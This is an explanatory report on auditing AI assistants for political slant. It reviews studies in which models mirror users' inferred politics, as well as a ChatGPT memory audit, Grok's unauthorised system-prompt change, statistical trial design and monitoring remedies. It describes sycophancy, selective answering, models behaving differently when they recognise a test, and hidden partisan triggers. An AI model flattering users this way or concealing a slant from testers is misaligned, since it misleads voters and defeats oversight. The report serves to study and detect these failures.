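Tests that reveal nothing about the user have a similar problem. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* collected 30,990 answers to political questionnaires, varying only how the person asking described themselves. When the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models moved right of centre. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed little. The study concludes that the usual left-leaning results partly reflect a guess that the tester is progressive. But the models may lean left even without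 such a guess, and so have less room to move further left. In either case, a single score describes a model's answers to only one kind of user.

### How assistants learn to agree

Sycophancy arises largely from the way developers train models. A model first learns to predict text, and then learns from examples to follow instructions. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt. The developer uses these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The developer then adjusts the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

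People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and training can amplify even a mild preference. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 55% of the time. The reward model will then score agreement slightly higher, and an assistant trained only to maximise that score would agree every time. The tendency is usually weaker in practice because developers limit how far this training can change the model. But it can spread from harmless subjects to political ones unless the developer's rules for raters prevent it.

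Agreement can also be convenient for a developer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, by the political scientist Joan Timoneda, points out that journalists can quote a direct answer on abortion as the company's position, while a refusal makes the product less useful. An answer that agrees with the user largely avoids both problems. The assistant then tells different people different things, but each user sees only her own conversation and is unlikely to notice.

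### How an assistant can know a user's politics

An assistant needs some idea of what a user thinks in order to agree with her. She may have stated her views in the current conversation, or the assistant may infer them from earlier ones. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT remarks by invented people, either through its memory or custom instructions (standing notes that users write for the assistant). The remarks never stated anyone's politics, but ChatGPT's answers still followed the views they implied.

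*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a user's identity from that of her stated opinion. The researchers asked 13 models to comment on short news items. Each prompt included a description of the user's political group, an opinion, both, or neither. Three AI judges scored the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The group description alone moved every model towards the group's presumed views. Models that moved most in response to a group description tended to move least in response to an opinion, so researchers can learn little about one effect by testing only for the other.

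The group description sometimes outweighed what the user had said. When a user from a group called Committed Conservatives expressed a left-leaning opinion, two of the models moved almost 7 points to the right. Slant based on identity was also harder to spot. Replies left out one side's facts 20% of the time with a group description and 28% with an opinion, compared with 9% with neither. The study scored single replies, and Fu and colleagues think the shifts could be larger in real use, where a model's answers can move gradually toward the user's views over a long conversation.

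Evidence on the effect of memory is mixed. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agreed more when they had a profile of the user, but Llama 4 Scout was an exception, perhaps because it was poor at building profiles. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that, on one set of questions with correct answers, personalisation made no significant difference to how often eight of nine models agreed with users' false beliefs. It did increase emotional validation in more open-ended conversations. Memory may therefore slant answers about values more than answers about facts.

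### An experiment with scripted users

Timoneda's experiment adapts a method from research on discrimination, in which employers receive identical job applications under different names. Scripted users differed only in the views they expressed, which the researcher assigned at random. The experiment covered six systems and five topics. Abortion and Catalan independence are contested, while climate change and the evil of Nazism have settled answers. The fifth topic, pineapple on pizza, showed what the systems do when nothing is at stake. Each conversation went as follows:

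1. The user says hello and explains why the topic is on their mind.
2. Over four messages, the user describes their view, or says that they have none. They then thank the system.
3. The user asks a test question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and presses twice for a direct answer.
4. On political topics, the user asks the system to place them on a political scale from 0 to 10.

Abortion, Catalan independence and climate change each had five kinds of user, ranging from strongly on one side to strongly on the other. Nazism had two and pizza had three. Each topic also had a version in which the user revealed nothing before the test question, which makes 25 versions in all. Timoneda ran each one 50 times per system:

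25 × 6 × 50 = 7,500 conversations.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer took a position and scored those that did from 0 to 10. Both were also among the systems tested, but the main results held with either judge alone.

The study counts an answer as a refusal if the system gives no view of its own, even if it explains both sides well. On abortion, such an answer is close to the default in OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, so a high refusal rate is a fault only if the system takes a position with some users and withholds it from others.

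#### Speech regimes

Timoneda calls a system's overall pattern its speech regime. This is the policy, whether the developer wrote it or it emerged in training, that governs whom the system answers on a topic, what it tells them, and what it conveys when it takes no position. There are five types:

- **Engager.** It takes a position with most users, and the position moves towards the user's own.
- **Abstainer.** It takes a position with almost nobody.
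- **Selective abstainer.** It takes positions mainly with users of certain views.
- **Conditional engager.** It rarely takes a position, but follows the user when it does.
- **Fixed position.** It gives nearly everyone the same answer.

An average can hide these differences. On a 0-to-10 scale, an assistant that answers 10 to liberal users and 0 to conservative users averages 5. An assistant that refuses to answer also averages 5 if the tester scores each refusal as 5.

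#### Results on abortion

On this table's scale, 0 means abortion should be illegal in all cases and 10 means it should be legal in all cases. The averages include only answers that took a position.

| System | Refusals | Average answer to strongly conservative users | Average answer to strongly liberal users | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 | 8.4 | Engager |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers to compare | Too few answers to compare | Selective abstainer |
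| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 | 4.1 | Conditional engager |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 | 8.2 | Conditional engager |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 | 8.4 | Conditional engager |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None | None | Abstainer |

GPT-5.5 has a common slant and also mirrors users' views. When users revealed nothing about themselves, its first answers averaged 6.8, which leans towards legality. Its answers were more liberal than that for strongly liberal users and more conservative for strongly conservative ones. Those two groups' scores were 4.8 and 8.4, so a tester who averaged them would get 6.6 and find the lean but miss the 3.6-point gap.

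Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of those conservative users got a liberal answer and others a conservative one, so Claude was not simply telling them what they wanted to hear. But it still treated users unequally, because it stated its view mainly to one side.

Some systems had already taken a side before the test question. DeepSeek declined about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but its earlier replies to users' descriptions of their views had moved towards those views. By the last description, its replies averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones. A test that scores only the final answer would not detect this shift.

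#### Results on other topics

Every system adapted its answers to the user's view on pizza, so those that showed restraint on abortion were able to adapt. Restraint also varied between political topics. On Catalan independence, Claude refused 96% of the time, whatever the user's view. DeepSeek mostly took a position, and its answers ranged from 1.7 for strong opponents of independence to 9.8 for strong supporters.

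Answers on settled questions varied much less between users. All six systems condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it. On climate change, four systems' answers to the most sceptical and most accepting users differed by less than 0.2 points. Grok was the main exception. Its first answers averaged 9.6 when users revealed nothing, but its answers to strong sceptics averaged 6.8. Between 22 and 31% of its answers to sceptics sided with them outright. Gemma took no position in almost half of its answers to sceptics.

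In the abortion conversations, the user later asked whether people should have free access to guns. When Grok took a position, it said "yes" in 35% of its answers to strongly anti-abortion users and in none of its answers to users who favoured abortion rights. No other system's answers on guns followed the user's view on abortion. The Grok result is less certain than the others because it was not statistically significant when Claude was the only judge. Grok had also just been asked to guess the user's politics, which may have made its answers on guns more likely to follow the user's view on abortion.

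#### A change between Grok releases

Timoneda ran the same abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. When Grok 3 took a position, it moved towards the user's side, whether liberal or conservative. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 averaged 4.4 and 3.6 for the same groups, and 0.8 for strongly conservative users. It still accommodated conservatives but no longer accommodated liberals. It also took a position more often with moderate conservatives, in 33% of answers, up from 13%.

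With refusals scored as 5, Grok's overall average fell only from 5.1 to 4.7, so an ordinary bias score would barely have shown the change. Some of the averages for particular users are based on as few as 20 answers, and the data cannot show whether xAI intended the change. Grok 3 is no longer available, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the earlier conversations. Testers who want to track an assistant across releases should therefore keep the scripts and the full answers from each one.

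### An audit of people's own accounts

Scripted users have no history with an assistant. To test accounts with a history, the Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. From 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections, a browser extension sent questions through each person's own account. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice. One, almost the same as the bookkeeper's, was which Senate candidate to choose in Texas if the user's main concern was the cost of living.

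The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The judges received all four answers together in random order, with no indication of which had used memory. Participants had described their politics to the researchers, who did not pass this on to ChatGPT.

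#### Separating memory from chance

ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so a difference between one answer with memory and one without could be random. The repeated answers show how large such random differences are. Suppose a Republican's four answers to one question get these scores:

| Setting | First answer | Second answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 0 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
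| Memory on | +1 | +1.5 | +1.25 |

1. **Measure the random variation.** The two answers without memory differ by 0.5, although nothing about the user or the question changed.
2. **Compare across settings.** Each answer with memory can be paired with each answer without it. The four gaps are 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which average 1.
3. **Subtract.** The extra gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is how much memory changed the slant beyond random variation, in either direction.
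4. **Find the direction.** The average with memory minus the average without it is 1.25 − 0.25 = +1, a move towards the user's own party. For a Democrat, a move of −1 would count as the same thing.
5. **Average over all users and questions.** One set of four answers proves little, because random differences could easily produce this pattern. Over many sets, they mostly cancel out.

The direction in step 4 is a better test of sycophancy than the extra gap, which would not by itself prove that memory tilts answers towards the user's side. The gap could also appear if memory made answers more erratic, or if it pushed some people's answers towards their party and others' away from it.

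#### What the audit found

Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 SD more than two answers without memory did, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 SD (about 0.08 points) towards the user's party. These figures are in SDs of the answers' slant, while the 0.1 SD benchmark for persuasion is in SDs of voters' views, so they cannot be compared. The audit did not measure whether anyone's views changed.

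Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice openly endorsed a candidate, and both used memory. In the other answers, the slant seemed to come from what they emphasised, because the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to the project's post. Memory affected slant most on questions about news.

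Individual answers could change much more than the average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about the cost of prescription drugs got −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Memory moved the Ohio answer towards the user's party and also made it more balanced, so a shift towards the user does not always increase slant.

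The researchers call their analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. The evidence on direction is also weaker than the evidence for the extra gap (p < 0.05 versus p < 0.001). Switching memory off does not hide everything about the user, so the audit may miss some personalisation. The audit also covers only one assistant and a few days before one election.

#### Why the two studies differ

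The shifts were far larger in Timoneda's experiment than in the audit. Timoneda's scripted users described their views just before the test question and then demanded a direct answer. The people in the audit asked one question, and ChatGPT could draw only on their past conversations. Timoneda also used developer APIs, which leave out some of the instructions and memory features in consumer products.

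The audit better shows how memory changes the answer to a neutral question. The experiment is more relevant when a user complains about taxes for five messages before asking about the bond. Neither study tests the combined effect of memory and earlier messages in the conversation, although the bookkeeper's assistant might well draw on both.

### Which kinds of adaptation are legitimate

Some answers should depend on who is asking. The bookkeeper needs the ballot for her own address, and someone who struggles with legal language needs simpler wording. If the bookkeeper says that living costs matter most to her, the assistant can begin with the bond's effect on her tax bill. The assistant can do all of this without knowing which party the user supports.

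A tester can turn this into a rule by keeping the user's address, reading level and stated priorities the same and changing only their politics. Unless the user asked for a partisan answer, the facts, the strength of the evidence and the willingness to answer should stay the same. An assistant would break this rule if it told only opponents of the bond about other counties' overruns, or played down climate science for sceptics, as Grok did.

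Inferred priorities are a harder case. An assistant might guess from the bookkeeper's liberal views that she cares more about hospital beds than taxes, and put the beds first. Fu and colleagues found that such a guess can even override what a user has said, which strengthens the case for asking her instead.

The opposing view is that an assistant should serve its user's values. A good adviser does not give a pacifist and a soldier the same advice about candidates, and an assistant that ignored two years of conversations would waste the user's time. On this view, the answers in the Princeton audit may have shifted only because Democrats and Republicans care about different things. A helpful answer to each would emphasise different facts, and a judge looking for slant would count that difference as bias.

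This argument is convincing when a user asks for advice and has stated or confirmed the values the assistant applies. It is weaker for the Princeton results, because each question was identical in all four copies. Any priority stated in a question was therefore also present with memory off, so the shift came from something else in the user's history. That could include other values she had stated earlier, and the published results do not separate these from guesses about her party. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* suggests a reasonable middle course for political discussions, in which the assistant recognises the user's views but also offers other perspectives where appropriate.

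### Reinforcement or a common slant

For election results, giving every user the same slant is a greater concern than mirroring each user's views. If an assistant moved everyone 1 point towards the bond, average support would rise by 1 point. If it moved each user 1 point towards the side they already favoured, and 60% favoured the bond, average support would rise by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. Mirroring also mostly gives people answers they already agree with, so it changes fewer votes.

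Personalisation could weaken the effect of a common slant, because a left-leaning assistant cannot win over many conservatives if it gives them right-leaning answers, as happened in the questionnaire study when users stated their politics. But in real accounts, memory moved ChatGPT's answers by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, so a common slant of even half a point would reach conservative users almost unchanged.

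Reinforcement does a different kind of harm. A supporter of the bond who never hears about the overruns may keep a view she would otherwise have changed, and a survey would record no effect because her answer stayed the same. This can happen even if, as the experiments on weakening and strengthening attitudes suggest, agreement does not make her more confident.

The ranking could change as assistants remember more. The audit gives a first estimate for one product. Repeating it with people who have used an assistant for different lengths of time would show whether the shift grows as the assistant stores more of a user's history. Until then, testers should report the average slant and the gap between users separately, because a developer could reduce one while increasing the other.

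## Deciding whether the evidence shows the norm is kept

A developer that calls its assistant neutral is making several claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had responded appropriately to all 600 prompts in a test of its election policy. Half the prompts were harmful requests, such as creating election misinformation, and half were legitimate. The result is good evidence that the model refuses to help with misuse, but a model with the same score could still favor one side of a ballot measure, for instance by describing every hospital bond in terms of its cost and leaving out what it would fund.

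The table separates the claims and gives the evidence that would support or refute each one.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | Refuting evidence | Who can gather it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is public | A dated text that defines a breach, with current system prompts and past versions | An instruction in use that the published text omits or contradicts | Anyone can read the text, but only insiders and regulators can confirm that it is complete |
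| The model follows the rule in tests | Little slant on prompts the developer did not choose, for users on each side | A consistent lean, or unequal treatment of the two sides | Any researcher who can query the model |
| The product follows it in real accounts | The same result in the consumer app, with memory and search on | Answers whose facts change with the user's politics | Researchers with volunteers, or the developer |
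| Users' views do not move in one direction | A randomised trial that rules out any shift above a margin fixed in advance, compared with an even-handed version | A shift clearly above the margin | The developer, or a well-funded research team |
| All this stays true after updates | Repeated tests with the same prompts, and a log of changes | A change in answers that the log does not explain | Anyone who saves full answers from each release |

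Finding one secret instruction to favour a party would refute the claim that the rule is public. Good answers cannot prove that no such instruction exists, however many there are. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* proposes that developers document at least when a system takes a position, whether that depends on the user, how it varies by topic, and how it changes between releases.

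### Why a non-significant difference does not prove neutrality

Suppose a developer gives its assistant to 100 people and an even-handed version to another 100. A month later, average support for the hospital bond differs between the groups by 0.05 SD. The difference is not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily produce a gap this large even if the assistant had no effect. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.23 to +0.33 SD. An effect at the top of that range would raise support from 50% to about 63%, so the developer could not use this test to claim that its assistant does not influence users.

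Researchers often make the same mistake. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost always because a result was non-significant. The mistake also gives developers an incentive to run smaller trials, which are less likely to detect a real slant.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the effect is negligible. It works as follows:

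1. Before collecting data, the researchers fix a margin, which is the smallest effect that would matter.
2. They run the trial and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the effect.
3. If the whole interval lies inside the margin in both directions, they conclude that any effect is too small to matter. If the true effect were as large as the margin, they would reach this conclusion wrongly no more than 5% of the time.

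With a margin of 0.05 SD, or about 2 percentage points on an evenly divided question, the assistant fails in the trial of 200 people. Suppose a second trial, with 20,000 people in each group, finds an effect of 0.025 SD. That effect is statistically significant, but its 90% interval, about 0.01 to 0.04 SD, is within the margin, so the assistant passes. An ordinary significance test would have favoured the assistant in the small trial, even though that trial provides almost no information about the effect.

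#### Fixing the margin in advance

Researchers who see the interval before choosing an equivalence margin can always choose one wide enough to contain it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI graders, derived its margins from its own data, so it uses them only to rule out larger effects, not to prove equivalence. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, requires researchers to state how small an effect must be to count as negligible before they claim to have found a negligible effect.

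The smallest effect that a sample can reliably detect would be a poor margin for testing assistants, though Lakens suggests it as an option for researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for choosing one. With 100 people per group, the margin would be 0.41 SD, which is larger than the effect of a conversation designed to persuade.

Votes are a better basis for setting the margin. Suppose half of all voters use an assistant, and a regulator wants to rule out a net change of more than 0.5% of the electorate. The margin among users is then 1 percentage point, which corresponded to 0.034 SD in Kalla's eight-week trial. The 0.1 SD benchmark would be too loose, since it allows a shift of about 4 points.

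Passing an equivalence test, even one with a strict margin, does not prove that a chatbot's answers are neutral. Under the earlier assumptions about the precision of Kalla's trial, its 90% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.09 SD. A chatbot that spent eight weeks covertly arguing against its users could therefore have passed a test with a margin of 0.1 SD. A trial of users' views can put an upper bound on the harm a slant does, but finding out whether there is a slant requires examining the answers themselves.

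### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people in each arm (n) depends on the size of the effect in SDs (d):

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula squares d, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. An equivalence test needs slightly more people, about 17.1 divided by the square of the margin.

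| Effect or margin | What it corresponds to | People per arm to detect the effect | People per arm to rule out an effect this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | One overtly persuasive conversation | About 120 | About 130 |
| 0.1 SD | The benchmark from human influence | About 1,570 | About 1,710 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | About 13,600 | About 14,800 |

The figures in the last column hold only if the true effect is exactly zero. If it were 0.01 SD, ruling out an effect of 0.034 SD would take about 21,500 people per arm.

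Asking people for their views before the trial reduces these numbers, because much of the variation in later answers comes from differences that already existed. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* gives a formula for the gain: the 2024 paper shows that confidence intervals shrink to √(1 − r²) of their former width. The required sample shrinks to 1 − r² of its former size. With a correlation of 0.8:

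13,600 × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 4,900 people per arm.

The equivalence test would need about 5,300 people per arm. A correlation of 0.8 is realistic for settled attitudes. *Sharp Bounds on the Variance of General Regression Adjustment in Randomized Experiments* (2024) reports 0.83 in the placebo group of an experiment on prejudice against Arabs. Views on a hospital bond people have just heard of are probably less stable. At a correlation of 0.5, detecting 0.034 SD would still take about 10,200 people per arm.

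### Who can run such trials

A university team can test for an effect of 0.1 SD, but a covert effect as small as the one Kalla estimated is close to the smallest it can measure. If Kalla's 3,160 participants were split equally between the three groups and their answers had a correlation of 0.8, the trial could reliably detect effects of about 0.07 SD or more. Chen and colleagues recruited 19,145 people, but their survey experiments were much easier to run than a trial in which people use an assistant for months.

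Good design lowers the cost considerably. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, estimated that an example canvassing experiment would cost over $1 million with the usual methods and about $20,000 with four improvements. The improvements are recruiting people for online surveys from a defined list, such as the voter roll, surveying them before the treatment, combining several questions into one measure, and giving the comparison group an unrelated conversation. The $20,000 design has a standard error of 0.045 SD. Detecting an effect of 0.034 SD requires a standard error of about 0.012 SD, so the trial would need nearly 14 times as many people. If costs rose in proportion, it would cost about $275,000, not counting the assistant itself. A large research grant could pay for one such trial, but not for a trial of every popular assistant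 after every update.

Comparing only the people who raise the subject could help explain Kalla's result and would also save money. If 10% of users ask about the bond and a slant moves their views by 0.34 SD, the average effect across all users is 0.034 SD. Detecting that average effect would take about 13,600 users per arm. Comparing only those who ask would take about 1,360 per arm, of whom 136 would ask. This requires searching the conversations to find out who asked, and the comparison is valid only if the slant doesn't affect who asks.

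The developer of an assistant with 100 million users could recruit 10,000 participants if only 0.01% of users took part, but it would still have to survey them beforehand. Broockman and colleagues cite a study in which commercial and administrative data predicted people's presidential choice so poorly that adjusting for them would reduce the required sample by only 0.5%. Outsiders can check an assistant's answers, but the most precise trials of its influence will therefore probably need the cooperation of the developer, which has the most to lose from a bad result.

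### Failures that tests can miss

#### A changed system prompt

A test of Grok's answers in the week before 14 May 2025 would have found nothing wrong. Early on the 14th, someone made the unauthorised change to its system prompt that led to its "white genocide" claims, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that the new text told the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. The false claims continued for several hours. Heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users discovered the problem.

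Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever edited the prompt bypassed xAI's review process. Besides publishing its prompts, the company promised to add checks on employees' changes and set up a team to monitor for incidents around the clock. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

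Users noticed the May change because the answers were so out of place. They would probably not have noticed an instruction to mention the cost of public programmes first. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way for outsiders to detect such changes without seeing the prompt:

1. The monitor asks the assistant a fixed set of open political questions several times each, and saves the answers.
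2. Later, the monitor asks the same questions again.
3. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, averages each batch, and measures how similar the two averages are.
4. The software then shuffles answers between the batches many times. If the real batches are less similar than almost all the shuffled ones, the monitor reports a change.

The method gave the right verdict in 95 to 100% of comparisons across four models. It worked even when the new prompt told the model to let a belief in a conspiracy theory subtly guide its answers without mentioning the belief. But the method detects any change, so a harmless update to the assistant's writing style could trigger it. At the study's 5% threshold, daily checks of an unchanged assistant would also produce about 18 false alarms a year. The method also needs an unslanted starting point, because it can't detect a slant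 that was there from the first day.

#### Untested topics and conditions

A slant may affect only a few subjects. If it affects 2% of political topics and a tester draws 150 topics at random, the chance of missing all of them is:

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 5%.

The typical test would include about three slanted topics, too few to change an average noticeably, so testers should also report results by topic. The calculation no longer applies if the developer knows the list of topics beforehand and trains the model on it. Anthropic publishes its test prompts, which lets other people repeat the test but also makes it easier for developers to prepare a model for it. Outside testers should keep some of their prompts secret and replace them regularly.

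*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight small models a political questionnaire in 14 languages, and varied the instructions and the answer format. Language, instructions and format all strongly influenced the political positions the models appeared to hold. A county that prints its ballots in Spanish therefore has reason to want assistants tested in Spanish.

#### Recognised tests and hidden instructions

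A model could also behave well only when a prompt looks like a test. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* provides indirect evidence for this, since models' answers to questionnaires seemed to depend on who they inferred was asking, but it does not prove that models recognise tests and hide a slant. Testers can check for this by putting the same question in a realistic conversation, for example after a request for help with a household budget, and comparing the answers.

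Deliberate concealment is harder to detect. A developer, or one of its employees, could train a model to favour a party only in certain districts during the last week before an election. Testers would find this only if they happened to reproduce those conditions. Kröger and Barkett's method could detect the change when it began, but only if someone was monitoring accounts in those districts. Otherwise, the best chance of discovering it is through the company's training records or an employee who reports it.

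### Remedies and their costs

#### Published prompts and change logs

Publishing system prompts doesn't compromise users' privacy, and it lets anyone check them for partisan instructions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that only two of eight developers, Anthropic and xAI, published theirs. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to include the system prompt in their reports to the European Commission, which could compare it with what they tell the public.

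A published prompt is useful only if it is the one in use. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this line was missing from the company's published prompt history. He recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use. In September 2026, xAI's public code page showed no update to the prompts since 18 November 2025. An outsider could not tell whether xAI had left the prompts unchanged for ten months or the published copy was out of date.

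#### Access to the real product

Most researchers test models through an API, the interface developers use to build software. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to the APIs and consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Across seven systems and nine tests, scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

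The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy. Each item described a personal dispute in two versions with the roles reversed, and a model failed if it sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse in the consumer app than through the API, and one version of Gemini scored 19 points worse. The test did not cover politics, but a mirroring assistant likewise agrees with both sides on the hospital bond.

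When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated system prompts to their API requests, the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Some of the prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the API and the app may not always run the same model. Auditors therefore need to test the product itself.

This is practical with test accounts, which expose no real person's data. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 prompts every three hours. At that pace, a tester could collect 1,713 answers for each of two kinds of user in about three days, enough for an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 standard deviations in the answers' slant. The main obstacle is that companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of their apps. Developers should exempt registered auditors from that rule, but they should not be able to recognise the auditors' accounts, because they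 could then give those accounts better answers.

#### Donated conversations

Test accounts lack the years of history that might change an answer. Users can fill this gap by donating their conversations, but the people who volunteer may be unusual, and they choose what to share. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, began with 553 donated transcripts and kept only 145 after removing role-play and very short exchanges. The transcripts did not include each chatbot's settings, so the researchers could not tell how much users' choices had shaped the replies.

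The privacy risk is high because the bookkeeper's conversations include her blood test and the names of her clients, who have not consented. For the largest collection in the study by Zu, users were asked for consent twice, and personal details were removed or masked before release. But the assistant may have used those details to guess a user's politics, so removing them can also remove the explanation for a slanted answer. The Princeton audit avoided much of this problem by sending its own questions through volunteers' accounts instead of collecting their past conversations.

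#### Randomised holdouts

In a holdout, a developer keeps a random group of users on an earlier or more even-handed version of its assistant and compares their views with everyone else's. This is the most direct way to measure whether an update changes people's views, and the developer already has enough users to do it. Participants should give consent because the trial records their political views, and no developer should give people a deliberately slanted version without their consent.

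The developer also has an interest in the result. It could choose an unimportant policy, stop the trial when the results suit it, or never publish. An outside team should therefore fix the margin, register the plan, assign users to groups and publish the result whatever it is. A separate survey firm could hold the answers and receive only each participant's group from the developer, so that the developer doesn't acquire a list of its users' political opinions. In the experiment on social media creators, the researchers who managed the programme similarly had no access to the data.

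#### Outside review

Outside reviewers can examine training instructions, unpublished prompts and records of who changed them, which tests of an assistant's answers don't reveal. Their independence depends on who chooses them, who pays them, and whether they can publish without permission. Besides the two organisations already mentioned, Anthropic is working with The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, on its review of political conversations. Several groups with different politics are better than one, but Anthropic still selected them. A regulator or an independent fund could choose the reviewers instead, with a guarantee that they can publish their findings after removing security details and users' data.

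### A checklist for judging the evidence

Each row adds to the ones above it. A trial that finds no shift in users' views, for example, is weak evidence of neutrality if nobody has checked the assistant's answers.

| Strength | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | The developer states that its assistant is neutral | Almost anything |
| Weak | A public rule defines a breach, and the developer publishes its prompts and a log of changes | The model may not follow the rule, or the published prompts may be out of date |
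| Limited | The developer publishes its test prompts, full answers and results for each side | It may have chosen easy topics or trained on the test |
| Moderate | Outsiders get similar results with secret prompts and users of different politics | The consumer product may behave differently |
| Fairly strong | Outsiders confirm the results in the product and in volunteers' accounts, and repeat the tests after each update | A small slant may still move views, and hidden instructions may remain |
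| Strong | An independently run trial rules out a shift above a margin fixed in advance, and reviewers with access to internal records find no hidden instructions | The next update may change the assistant, or a well-hidden trigger may have escaped notice |
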